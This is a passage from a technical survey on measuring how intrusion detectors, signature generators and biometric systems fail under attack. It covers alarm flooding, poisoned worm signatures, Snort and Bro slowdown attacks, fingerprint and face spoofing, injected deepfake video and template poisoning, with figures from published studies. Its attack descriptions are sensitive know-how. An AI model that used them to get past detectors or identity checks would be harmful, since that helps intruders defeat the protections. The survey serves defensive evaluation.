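He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He also cites much older advice about burglar alarms, which says that an intruder should break in during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

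### Alarms per analyst-hour

The false positive rate does not show how much work false alarms cause, because the number of alarms also depends on the amount of traffic and on what counts as an event. At a rate of 0.1%, a network with a million events a day produces 1,000 false alarms, and a network with a tenth of the traffic produces 100. Axelsson counts every ten log entries as one event, so the same rate gives 100 false alarms a day instead of the 1,000 it would give if each entry were an event. Alarms per analyst-hour avoids both problems, and an operator can compare it directly with the number of alarms one analyst can investigate in an hour.

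Suppose ten analysts are on duty around the clock and each alarm takes five minutes, so each analyst can handle 12 an hour. Before the attack in the example, each analyst receives 4.5 alarms an hour and the team keeps up. During the attack, each receives 42 an hour, and the team can investigate only 2,880 of the day's 10,089 alarms. If it picks them at random, it finds about 26 of the 100 intrusions instead of 90. The detector's false negative rate is still 10%, but the detector and analysts together miss 74% of intrusions.

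Many teams have little spare capacity even without an attack. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites a figure of more than 17,000 alerts a week, or about 100 an hour, for a typical large organisation, with over half considered false. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) cites a finding that false positives overwhelm 64% of security teams, and notes that analysts often ignore alerts, pass them to colleagues or disable rules. This is part of alert fatigue, which *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes as a loss of attention and consistency under many alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure.

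The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alert and skim the rest by severity, which creates blind spots. An attacker can exploit these blind spots, and they may outlast the overload. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions added to silence false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. After a burst of false alarms, an operator should therefore check which rules the team has switched off, as well as whether the alarm rate has returned to normal.

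### Flooding analysts with alarms

In alarm flooding, an attacker sets off alarms on purpose, most simply by sending traffic that the detector should flag. *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025) describes a test in which a ping flood against four Snort sensors produced more than 103,000 alerts. The sensors kept working, and the false positive rate did not rise because the alerts were correct. An analyst could filter out these near-identical alerts, so a fair measure of workload counts alarms after the system has grouped the repeats.

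Harmless traffic can also set off alarms in detectors that use machine learning. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, studied factory networks in which sensors publish their readings through a protocol called MQTT. Their attacker controls one sensor and knows nothing about the detector's training data or parameters. The attacker sends valid messages containing sensor readings, with the topic and content chosen to trigger an alarm. Between 80.19% and 100% of attempts caused false alarms, depending on the model.

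This weakness was not visible in the clean data. In the most widely used dataset for such networks, about 20% of the benign packets are MQTT packets, and none of the 14 attack classes uses MQTT. The trained detector classified ordinary MQTT packets as benign with almost complete confidence. Ahsan and Liu describe the effect as a sideways movement of the operating point on the ROC plot: the false positive rate rises while the detection rate stays the same. An evaluator who tracks only the detection rate will therefore miss this attack, but would notice evasion, which moves the point downwards.

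The success rate does not measure how false alarms affect analysts' work, so Ahsan and Liu also modelled the queue of alerts awaiting investigation. Over one day, a small proportion of false alarms increased the delay before analysts investigated genuine alerts from about 9.5 to 11.4 hours. The initial 9.5-hour delay suggests that the modelled team was already struggling to keep up. A team with more spare capacity might handle the same number of false alarms with little added delay, so a result of this kind should be reported with the workload before the attack.

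After retraining on the crafted messages, the detectors accepted them but detected far fewer real attacks of several types. An overall detection rate could hide this drop if those types were rare in the test data.

Research on reducing false alarms does not always account for an attacker who wants to cause them. The threat model in *BARS* (2026), a method for choosing a detector's features, covers only attackers who try to avoid being flagged and do not adapt to the detector. A low false positive rate under those conditions is weak evidence of resistance to alarm flooding.

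A flood can also cause false alarms about its victims. In *Observability, Not Placement* (2026), 5 to 15 compromised devices in a simulated city network transmit at two to eight times their normal rate. The shared gateway overflows and also loses packets from harmless devices, which can make those devices look suspicious. The study labels them as benign, so any alarm about them counts as a false positive. An evaluation that excluded these devices would understate the harm from the flood.

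### When a false alarm blocks a user

An intrusion detection system only raises alarms, whereas an intrusion prevention system also blocks the traffic it flags. A false positive from a detection system wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but one from a prevention system cuts off a legitimate user, possibly without any analyst noticing. For a prevention system, an evaluator should therefore measure what share of legitimate requests or users it blocks and for how long.

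The length of a block can matter as much as the false positive rate. Suppose each user makes 50 requests a day and the detector's errors are independent. At a false positive rate of 1%, a system that drops only flagged requests wrongly drops one request per user every two days on average. A system that blocks the user for the rest of the day after a flag locks out 39% of users at some point each day, or 5% if the false positive rate is 0.1%.

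Legitimate users can also lose access when every classification is correct. Barreno and colleagues suggest that an attacker could send real intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate host, so that the system blocks that host. Because flagging those malicious packets is correct, the evaluator will see the harm only by also counting the legitimate traffic that the host can no longer send.

### Poisoned signatures

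Some prevention systems generate their own blocking rules. Researchers developed automatic signature generators to stop worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine faster than people can respond. A generator collects suspicious traffic, looks for recurring byte strings, and uses them as signatures. A filter at the edge of the network then blocks any traffic containing one.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, made one of these systems, Autograph, produce signatures that match normal requests. The attack has three steps:

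1. The attacker's machines try to connect to many addresses and fail, so Autograph classifies the machines as scanners looking for victims.
2. The same machines connect successfully to the protected network and send many copies of a legitimate request, such as a request for a particular web page. Autograph treats this traffic as suspicious because it comes from scanners.
3. Autograph cuts the traffic into blocks and turns the most common blocks into signatures. The filter then blocks other people's requests for that page.

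Autograph can keep a blacklist of blocks from normal traffic that must not become signatures. Chung and Mok evaded the blacklist by sending random fragments of a normal request. Autograph divides a fragment at different places than it divides the full request, so some of the fragment's blocks are not on the blacklist even though they occur in the full request.

Chung and Mok tested this version on requests for three web pages, using two attacking machines and blacklisting every block of those requests. When the fragments were at least as long as Autograph's smallest block, at least 8 of the 10 rounds at each setting produced a signature. They reported the average number of distinct signatures per round and noted that one signature is enough to block the target request completely.

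The number of signatures does not show how many users would lose service. Many of the signatures matched every web request from Internet Explorer, while requests from other browsers would mostly have got through. The website's owner would need to know the share of legitimate requests blocked, broken down by page and browser. The experiment could not measure this because Chung and Mok fed Autograph only recorded attack traffic.

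Chung and Mok describe a second type of attack that testing each new signature on recent normal traffic would not catch. Web addresses often have predictable parts, such as the date on a news site or the number of the next security bulletin. A signature containing next week's date has a false positive rate of zero today but blocks that day's news when it appears. The operator therefore has to keep measuring the false positive rate after the signature goes into use.

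The allergy attack on Autograph works because the system mistakes harmless packets for worm traffic. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, showed that correct labels do not solve the problem. Their correlated-outlier attack puts misleading strings into real worm traffic. The target is Polygraph, a signature generator that can use a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each request a score by multiplying together one ratio for every known string i that the request contains:

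score = ∏ P(i | worm) / P(i | normal)

The attacker chooses strings that occur together in a small share of normal requests and adds a random selection of them to each copy of the worm.

For example, suppose that ten strings always occur together in normal requests, appearing in 5% of them, and that each copy of the worm contains three of the ten. Each string then appears in 30% of worm copies and 5% of normal requests, so it multiplies the score by 6. Every copy also contains the strings the worm needs to work. If those appear together in 0.1% of normal requests, they multiply the score by 1,000.

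| Request | Score |
|---|---|
| Normal request with all ten strings | 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million |
| Copy of the worm | 6³ × 1,000 = 216,000 |

Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks that 5% of normal requests. Polygraph sets its threshold to keep the false positive rate on normal training traffic below a limit chosen by the operator. With a limit of 1%, it would miss every copy of the worm, and with a limit of 10%, it would block those normal requests. The same poison can therefore violate integrity or availability, depending on the limit, and an evaluator who measured only one error rate might see no damage.

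The attacker can choose strings that belong to one type of request. In the example, everyone making that type of request would be blocked even though the overall false positive rate would be 5%, so the evaluator needs a separate rate for each service. Newsome and colleagues calculated how common the strings could be for the attack to work, but did not measure how much traffic it blocked. Like the allergy experiments, their analysis shows that the attack is feasible but not how much service users would lose.

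### Inputs that exhaust the detector

An algorithmic-complexity attack uses inputs that take far longer to process than ordinary ones. It can overload a detector with very little traffic, and the same kind of attack can slow down language models. The best-known measurements come from two detectors that do not use machine learning, but a learned detector can have the same weakness if some inputs take much longer to process than others.

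Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, attacked Bro, an open-source intrusion detector. To spot machines that probe many ports, Bro stored combinations of source address and port in a hash table. Such a table uses a formula to assign each entry to one of many buckets, so that the program has to search only one bucket at a time. Bro's formula was so simple that Crosby and Wallach could work out 65,536 combinations that all fell into the same bucket. Bro then had to compare each new entry with all the earlier ones. For n entries, this takes

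0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1) / 2

comparisons, or about 2.1 billion for 65,536 entries.

Bro needed 44.5 minutes of processor time for these packets, compared with 0.86 minutes for the same number of random ones. Its speed fell from about 1,200 packets a second to 24. When packets arrived faster than Bro could process them, they filled a queue, and the operating system began to discard them:

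| Attack traffic | Packets dropped |
|---|---|
| 16 kilobits per second | 31% |
| 16 kilobits per second, in a more costly order | 71% |
| 64 kilobits per second | 75% |
| 160 kilobits per second | 78% |

Drop rates varied widely around these averages. Bro alternated between falling behind and catching up, and the system dropped almost every packet that arrived while Bro caught up. Crosby and Wallach called the attack "an excellent precursor to another network attack", but they ran it on an otherwise idle network. The drop rates therefore measure the loss of attack packets and are only indirect evidence of how many intrusions Bro would miss.

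Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, attacked Snort and directly counted the intrusions it missed. Snort's rules consist of several conditions that a packet must meet. For example, a rule might look for "fmt=mp3", "player=", ".exe" and "overflow" in turn. If "overflow" is missing, Snort goes back and tries every other combination of the earlier matches. Fifty copies of each of the first three strings take up only 900 bytes of a packet, but make Snort search for "overflow" 50³ = 125,000 times.

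About 8% of Snort's more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree. The worst attack took 1.5 million times as long to process per gigabyte as average traffic. In a live test, Smith and colleagues launched 300 copies of a known exploit over five minutes, with ordinary traffic in the background, and sent costly packets to keep Snort busy:

| Costly packets | Kilobits per second | Exploits detected |
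|---|---|---|
| None | – | 300 |
| Two every 60 seconds | 0.4 | 220 |
| Two every 15 seconds | 1.6 | 6 |
| One every 5 seconds | 2.4 | 4 |
| One every 3 seconds | 4.0 | 0 |
| Twenty at the start | 0.8 | 0 |

(The paper's text gives 222 for the second row.) Bandwidth alone is a poor measure of attack strength here. Sending twenty packets at the start hid every exploit, while an attack that used twice the bandwidth let Snort detect six. A security evaluation curve for this attack would also need to specify the timing.

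The false negative rate shows the damage only if it counts the intrusions that Snort never examined. Snort's rules still correctly classified the packets it did examine, so error rates calculated from those packets alone would not reveal the problem. An operator who doesn't know how many intrusions to expect can monitor processing time and dropped packets instead. In the live test, the only signs of trouble were high processor use and an occasional warning about a port scan.

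Smith and colleagues fixed the flaw by having Snort remember which conditions it had already tried at each position in a packet. Snort then detected all 300 exploits during the two attacks that had previously made it miss every one, and packets that were slow to process took less than ten times as long as average traffic. Snort's developers adopted the fix. The fix limits how often Snort can repeat any step of a rule, so the protection does not depend on having tested the worst possible packet. But it covers only this kind of repetition, and in preliminary work with other attacks, Smith and colleagues slowed Snort by a factor of up to 1,000.

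In this test, Snort monitored the network from the side, so traffic kept flowing when Snort fell behind. Smith and colleagues note that a prevention system that all traffic must pass through can lose packets instead. The main harm from overload is missed intrusions for a monitoring system, and delayed or lost legitimate packets for a system in the path of the traffic.

The public vulnerability record for the Snort flaw, which Intruder republishes, mentions a "detection outage" but lists only a partial loss of availability and no loss of integrity. That may fairly describe the effect on Snort itself, but the outage let 300 exploits into the network behind it.

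## Fake fingerprints and faces presented to a biometric system

Biometric systems verify identity from traits such as fingerprints and faces. In a spoofing attack, also called a presentation attack, an intruder tries to pass as an authorized user by presenting a gelatin fingertip, a printed photograph or a video on a phone screen. This is a targeted evasion attack on integrity, since the attacker wants the system to accept them as one particular person.

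### Matching scores and two kinds of impostor

When a user enrols, the system stores a reference template of each trait. Later the user claims an identity and presents the trait again. A program called a matcher compares the new sample with the template and gives a matching score, which increases with their similarity. The system accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold.

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine users it refuses. If "positive" means "flagged as malicious", these are the false negative rate and the false positive rate, respectively. Biometrics papers often swap these two names by treating genuine users as the positive class, as *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks* (Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, 2014) does. Many papers also report the genuine acceptance rate, which is one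 minus the false rejection rate.

The usual false acceptance rate covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who claim someone else's identity but present their own finger or face. Evaluators can easily simulate these attempts by comparing each person's sample with everyone else's template. The result depends on who the impostors are. In a US government test described in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, impostors who matched the victim's demographics were 10 times more successful than random ones. But even a test with well-matched impostors does not measure how the system would treat a copy of the victim's own trait, so evaluators need a separate acceptance rate for fakes.

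### One perfect copy against two matchers

Some systems check several traits, and many people believe that an attacker would then have to fake them all. Biggio and colleagues tested this belief on a system that combines a fingerprint score and a face score using a likelihood ratio:

ratio = p(both scores | genuine user) / p(both scores | impostor)

The system accepts the user if the ratio reaches a threshold. Biggio and colleagues treated the two scores as independent within each class, so the ratio is the product of a fingerprint ratio and a face ratio. In this made-up example, the threshold is 100:

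| Person | Fingerprint ratio | Face ratio | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 2,000 | 20 | 40,000 | Accepted |
| Ordinary impostor | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Refused |
| Impostor with a perfect fingerprint copy | 2,000 | 0.1 | 200 | Accepted |
| Impostor with a perfect face copy | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | Refused |

Here the fingerprint matcher separates genuine users from impostors better than the face matcher does, so its ratios are more extreme. A strong fingerprint match can therefore outweigh a face that doesn't match, so an attacker gains more by faking the fingerprint than the face.

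The real scores came from a public NIST collection covering 517 users. For each matcher, every user has one genuine score and 516 impostor scores, which makes 517 genuine and 266,772 impostor scores in all. Biggio and colleagues estimated the score distributions from 80% of the data and tested the system on the rest. They did not make any fakes. To simulate a perfect copy, they replaced an impostor's score for one trait with a genuine user's score and left the other score unchanged. At a threshold suited to a fairly secure application, the results were:

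| Person | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Genuine user | 90% |
| Ordinary impostor | 0.1% |
| Impostor with a perfect face copy | About 10% |
| Impostor with a perfect fingerprint copy | About 70% |

Figures from Biggio and colleagues show that adding a face check to a fingerprint system makes it more secure against a fake fingerprint, though the fake alone is still usually enough to gain access. A perfect copy scores the same as the real trait, so a fingerprint-only system that accepts 90% of genuine users would also accept 90% of perfect copies. Adding the face check lowers that to 70%. Biggio and colleagues concluded that the combined system was no more secure than either of its matchers alone, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The 70% is also less precise than the number of scores suggests, because the simulation reused only about 103 genuine scores from the test set for more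 than 50,000 impostor attempts.

The comparison between 0.1% and 70% is fair because both rates apply at the same genuine acceptance rate. Spoofing changes the impostors' scores but not the threshold or the genuine users' scores, so the system still accepts 90% of genuine users. On the ROC plot, every operating point moves sideways towards higher false acceptance. Comparing the two curves at the same false acceptance rate would involve two different thresholds. To accept only 0.1% of the fingerprint copies, the operator would have to raise the threshold and refuse many more genuine users. That calculation may help someone planning a defence, but it does not describe how the system, at its current threshold, responds to a fake.

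Accuracy is useless here because impostor scores outnumber genuine ones by 516 to 1. A system that refused everyone would be 99.8% accurate on these data. At the chosen threshold, the real system is 99.9% accurate without spoofing. If one impostor in a thousand used a perfect fingerprint copy, accuracy would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, even though the system would accept 70% of those copies.

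### How good are real copies?

The perfect-copy assumption saves evaluators from having to make fakes, but Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that it may be too pessimistic. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments with real fakes showing that the assumption could overstate the danger, although faking one trait was still enough to defeat systems that used both a face and a fingerprint.

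Experiments at the University of Cagliari, where these researchers worked, show how large the difference can be. The systems combined the scores with a likelihood ratio, and their thresholds let in 1% of ordinary impostors:

| Fake | Real fakes accepted | Predicted for perfect copies |
|---|---|---|
| Latex fingerprint | 65% | 95% |
| Silicone fingerprint | 21% | 97% |
| Photograph similar to the enrolled image | 1.2% | 1.4% |
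| Personal photograph supplied by the user | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The prediction was much too high for fingerprints, partly because a moulded copy does not reproduce every detail of the ridges. The owners cooperated in making these fakes, so a thief working from a print left on a glass might do worse. Photographs barely helped the attacker because the face matcher was much weaker than the fingerprint matcher, so its scores had little influence on the likelihood ratio.

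How a system combines scores can change which fake works. When the system simply added the two scores, it accepted 16% of the photographs similar to the enrolled images and 28% of the latex fingerprints. With the likelihood ratio, it accepted 65% of the latex fingerprints but refused only 5.5% of genuine users, compared with 17% for addition. Because the genuine acceptance rates differed, the lower latex figure doesn't by itself show that addition is safer.

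A perfect copy is not always the worst case either. Chingovska and colleagues describe "super-optimal" attacks, in which most fakes score higher than genuine users. This could happen if an attacker obtained the photograph used for enrolment, since a genuine user's face never looks exactly the same twice. The simulation is a useful warning before anyone has made a fake, but it does not reliably estimate the acceptance rate or guarantee an upper limit on it.

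### The measures in ISO/IEC 30107-3

Many systems include a fake detector, also called a liveness detector or presentation attack detector, which checks whether a sample comes from a live person. The international standard for testing these detectors is ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition is the second, from ISO (2023). It has separate measures for the detector and the whole system:

| Measure | What it counts | What it tests |
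|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of fakes of one type that the detector classifies as genuine | Fake detector |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks | Fake detector |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of impostors using one type of fake whom the system accepts | Whole system |
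| Relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR) | IAPAR plus the false rejection rate at the same threshold | Whole system |

APCER is a false negative rate and BPCER a false positive rate. A "type" is a set of fakes made by the same method, such as silicone fingerprints from one recipe. For a security assessment, the standard also defines an APCER for the most successful type that an attacker with a given level of knowledge, skill, resources and motivation could use.

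ISO explains the reason with an example in which two detectors each face ten types of fake, with 100 attempts per type. The first catches every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, while the second catches 85% of each type. The first has the better overall detection rate, 90% against 85%, but its worst-type APCER is 100%, compared with 15% for the second. An attacker who learned about the tenth type could get past the first detector every time. The first detector would be the better choice only if something else kept attackers from using that type.

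Published studies do not always follow this rule. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), which tests face systems at distances of up to 100 metres, defines APCER over all attacks together and averages it with BPCER. Its best model has an average error of 2.01%, which could mean that it accepts about 4% of fakes and flags no genuine users, or the opposite. The study's separate results for each class show that all the models did worst on genuine people, so the main problem at a distance was false alarms.

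One way to compare detectors is to fix one error rate and report the other. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, describes BPCER10, BPCER20 and BPCER100, which give the share of genuine presentations refused when APCER is 10%, 5% and 1%. The survey found that the most widely reported measure was still the equal error rate, the value at which APCER and BPCER are the same. Few operators would choose the threshold that makes them equal, since a bank or a phone maker is unlikely to want to accept fakes at the same rate as it refuses genuine customers.

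RIAPAR, which ISO added in the 2023 edition, is the sum of IAPAR and the false rejection rate. It prevents a system from looking secure because it refuses everyone. Such a system has an IAPAR of 0% and a false rejection rate of 100%, so its RIAPAR is 100%. In Biggio and colleagues' simulation, RIAPAR would be about 20% for perfect face copies and 80% for perfect fingerprint copies. RIAPAR gives both errors equal weight, so evaluations should also report the two rates separately.

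Some attackers want to avoid being recognised, for example by a camera that checks faces against a watch list. The standard's metric for these attacks is how often the system fails to identify a person using a disguise.

All these rates depend heavily on the fakes and the people who use them. According to ISO, the age, thickness, moisture and temperature of a fake fingerprint can affect the result, and tens of thousands of types are possible with current materials. ISO also warns that different laboratories may not get the same error rates, even in similar tests. An APCER above zero proves that a type of fake can work, but a more skilled tester might get a much higher rate. An APCER of zero doesn't prove that a type of fake never works. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

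### Combining a fake detector with a matcher

APCER alone does not show how often an attacker will get in, because a fake has to pass the matcher as well as the detector. Suppose a detector misses 10% of high-quality masks and the matcher accepts 90% of them. If the two decisions are independent, the whole system accepts 9%. Crude masks might have a higher APCER of 50% but match the victim only 2% of the time, so the system would accept 1% of them.

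Genuine users must pass both the detector and the matcher, so more of them are rejected than with either program alone. If each program independently rejects 5% of genuine users, together they reject 9.75%. Their errors may not be independent, since poor lighting can affect both, so an evaluator has to test the combination.

Chingovska and colleagues tested four face-matching systems on videos of 50 people. The attacks used printed photographs, and photographs and videos shown on a screen. The researchers chose each threshold using only genuine users and ordinary impostors:

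| System | Ordinary impostors accepted | Genuine users refused | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 0.05% | 0.24% | 91.5% |
| LGBPHS | 1.47% | 2.13% | 88.5% |
| GJet | 0.28% | 0.24% | 95.0% |
| ISV | 0.00% | 0.17% | 92.6% |

All four systems worked very well by the usual measures, but they accepted most fakes because they checked only for resemblance, and a good photograph resembles its subject. When the researchers combined each system with three detectors designed to spot fakes, no system accepted more than 6% of the fakes.

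The same threshold has to work for genuine users, ordinary impostors and impostors with fakes, which makes it difficult to choose. Some studies choose one threshold for ordinary impostors and another for fakes, but a deployed system can use only one at a time. Treating all impostors as a single group would make the weight given to fakes depend on the composition of the data set. For example, with 50 people and one fake for each genuine sample, comparing everyone with everyone else produces 49 ordinary impostor attempts for every attempt with a fake.

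The Expected Performance and Spoofability framework, which Chingovska and colleagues introduced, makes that choice explicit. It first combines the acceptance rate for ordinary impostors (FAR) with the acceptance rate for fakes (SFAR):

FAR_ω = ω × SFAR + (1 − ω) × FAR

The weight ω runs from 0 to 1. It can represent the share of impostors expected to use fakes or the relative cost of accepting one. A second weight, β, balances security against the false rejection rate (FRR):

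weighted error = β × FAR_ω + (1 − β) × FRR

For each pair of weights, the evaluator uses development data to find the threshold that makes the two terms of this sum as close to equal as possible. The evaluator then measures the weighted error on separate test data, so that the test results cannot influence the threshold. Plotting the weighted error against ω shows how a system would perform in different settings. For example, ω might be low for a supervised airport gate, where fakes are hard to use, and high for an unattended phone.

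The threshold should depend on ω, as GJet's results show. With β = 0.5, its weighted error at the original threshold is 0.26% if ω = 0, but 5% if ω = 0.1 and 24% if ω = 0.5. Raising the threshold lets in fewer fakes but refuses more genuine users. When Chingovska and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for ω, the ranking of the systems changed. ISV was best only when fakes were very rare. Once fakes were more common, GJet had the lowest weighted error, even though it had accepted the most fakes at the original threshold.

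The framework does not give operators a value for ω, and attackers may start using more fakes once they discover that fakes work. If ω is small, the weighted error can also be low even when the system accepts a high proportion of fakes. Chingovska and colleagues therefore also plot SFAR itself, which is the relevant measure for someone whose face an attacker has already copied.

### Government tests of fake detectors

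In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published results for 18 face liveness detectors in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Six were active, meaning they ask the user to do something such as turn their head, and 12 were passive. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 passive detectors met the limit for BPCER, but only one met the limit for APCER. Most of the passive detectors therefore wrongly rejected few enough genuine users but let in too many fakes.

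| Detector | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| PAD-P 9 (passive) | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| PAD-A 5 (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| PAD-A 2 (active) | 0% | About 6% |

PAD-A 2 stopped every fake but failed to meet the 5% limit for BPCER, while PAD-A 5 let some fakes through but passed on every measure. A buyer who cared mainly about security might reasonably prefer PAD-A 2.

Results can also depend on the type of fake. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's active detector blocked all fakes in classes A and B and its passive detector blocked all fakes in class C. These claims don't give either detector's worst result.

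Pass marks are specific to each test. An earlier round required both APCER and BPCER to be below 3%, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, so PAD-A 5's 2026 figures would have failed it. That round also counted a failure to respond as an error for genuine users but not for fakes. This makes sense for access control, since a detector that does not respond keeps both out. But it means a low APCER can partly reflect fakes the detector failed to process, which is why ISO has separate measures for non-response.

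The 2026 programme tested matchers and detectors in separate phases. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 matching systems met all the limits in the matching phase. Because of this separation, a buyer who combined a matcher and a detector that had both passed would not know the pair's IAPAR.

### Deepfake video that bypasses the camera

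Remote identity checks often run in a web browser, and an attacker can feed video directly into the data stream instead of holding a fake in front of the camera. Virtual camera software presents a video file to the browser as if it came from a physical camera. The attacker can play a prepared video of the victim or use a deepfake program to put the victim's face over their own in real time. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, so a good APCER under the standard is not evidence of protection against injected video. A detector trained to spot paper edges or screen reflections may miss injected video, which need not contain either.

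In *Virtual camera detection* (2025), Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at the identity verification company Verigram developed a detector that tests the camera and ignores the picture. The browser requests various image heights and frame rates from the camera, then records the reported values, the delivered values and how long each change takes. In one example, a real camera's response times ranged from 1.7 to 210, while a virtual camera's stayed between 0.8 and 1.6. The virtual camera also stopped changing its picture size after the fourth request. No single sign works for every device, so the researchers trained models on all these measurements.

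The researchers tested three models using data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and all three had an AUC above 0.9. They also reported APCER (the share of attacks classified as genuine) and BPCER (the share of genuine presentations classified as attacks). These measures are needed because a detector can have an AUC of 0.9 and still catch no attacks until it flags 10% of genuine users.

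The overall rates could also hide a problem for some users. The data include 225 attacks from Linux computers but only nine genuine Linux sessions. A model that learned to flag everything from Linux would classify about 96% of Linux sessions correctly while blocking every genuine Linux user. If a fifth of the data were set aside for testing, the test set would contain only about two genuine Linux sessions that could reveal this problem. An evaluator should therefore report BPCER for each platform and collect more genuine sessions where there are few.

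Attackers may also adapt, for example by making a virtual camera delay its responses to imitate hardware. A fair test would therefore include attackers who know which requests the browser makes. It should report the whole system's acceptance rate for each injection method, as IAPAR does for each type of physical fake.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* considers a different measure, the F1 score, which is better suited to digital manipulation of documents. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, so it depends on how common attacks are in the test. A detector that catches 90% of injected videos and flags 1% of genuine sessions would have an F1 of 0.90 on data with Verigram's mix of sessions, but its F1 would fall to 0.15 if only one session in a thousand were an attack.

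## Corrupted biometric templates and morphed photographs

An attacker who corrupts the stored reference can later get in with their own face, without presenting a fake fingerprint or a printed photograph each time. The corruption may also lock out the rightful user, so one attack can violate both integrity and availability.

### Templates that learn from each login

A face looks different with age, lighting or a new beard, so some systems keep updating a user's template after enrolment. In self-update, the system adds any new sample that matches the template closely enough, without anyone checking who presented it. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) reports that Apple's Face ID updates its templates after successful logins.

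In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, showed how an attacker could exploit self-update in a simple face recogniser. It converts each image into a list of numbers and stores the average of a user's n enrolled images as the template c. A new image x gets the score

s = 1 / (1 + ‖x − c‖)

The system accepts the user if s reaches one threshold, and updates the template if s also reaches a stricter threshold θ:

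c_new = c + (x − c) / n

The attacker claims the victim's identity and presents a series of fake faces, for example on paper. Each fake is as close to the attacker's own face as the update threshold allows. It lies a distance d = 1/θ − 1 from the current template, so it moves the template by d/n. If the attacker's average face is 2d away and n is 10, replacing the template takes 20 fakes.

That calculation keeps n fixed, so old images gradually lose influence. If the system retains them all, the attacker needs at least 10 × (e² − 1) ≈ 64 fakes, by the same formula as for Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector.

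### Both error rates during the attack

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 40 people with 60 webcam images each. They used ten images per person for enrolment, ten to set the thresholds and 40 for testing. Every person attacked every other person's account, which made 1,560 attacker–victim pairs. With n fixed at 10, the results were:

| Fakes presented | Attacker accepted with own face | Victim accepted |
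|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1% for most accounts | Varies widely; below 50% for several users |
| 5 | 10–20% | Almost unchanged |
| 10 | Close to 50% for most accounts | Much lower for most victims, and well below the attacker's rate |

After five fakes, an evaluator would see little more than an integrity violation. After ten, the attack also violates availability. Most attacks took 10 to 20 fakes to replace the template completely, but the attacker had a good chance of getting in before then.

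The simulation favoured the attacker, who knew the victim's template, the features, the update rule and both thresholds. The victim also never logged in during the attack, although genuine logins could have pulled the template back. On the other hand, the update threshold was so strict that, without an attack, most users' templates never changed, and those users carried the risk of self-update with no benefit.

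*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes an attacker with less information, who did not know the template but had a photograph of the victim, perhaps from a social network, that was similar enough to trigger an update. For the one pair of attacker and victim they plotted, the attack took more fakes than with perfect knowledge, but the attacker's acceptance rate was already high after half of them. The victim's acceptance rate fell quickly. Roli and colleagues call this a side-effect, which storing several templates per user can reduce. An attacker who wanted to lock the victim out could move the template towards any sufficiently different face.

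### A backdoor that leaves the owner's access intact

Lovisotto and colleagues object to these experiments because an attacker who can get a printed face past the camera could simply log in with a printed photograph of the victim. Poisoning's one advantage would be lasting access without further fakes, but it is a lot of extra work.

In one attack on biometric templates, the attacker wears glasses with coloured frames. The pattern on the frames moves a neural network's representation of the attacker's face towards the victim's. As the template shifts, the attacker switches to glasses that disguise less. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and knows the network, the type of classifier and the update threshold, but not the template.

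Lovisotto and colleagues simulated 1,000 attacker–victim pairs on three networks, adding the glasses to photographs digitally. Each template began with ten images, and the system never deleted old ones. An attack succeeded if the system then accepted at least half of the attacker's images without glasses. The ranges cover the three networks:

| How the system judges a new face | Success after 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
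|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average stored image | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| One-class SVM | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Distance to the nearest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

The last rule is so weak because a single poisoned image near the attacker's face is enough, however many genuine images the template contains.

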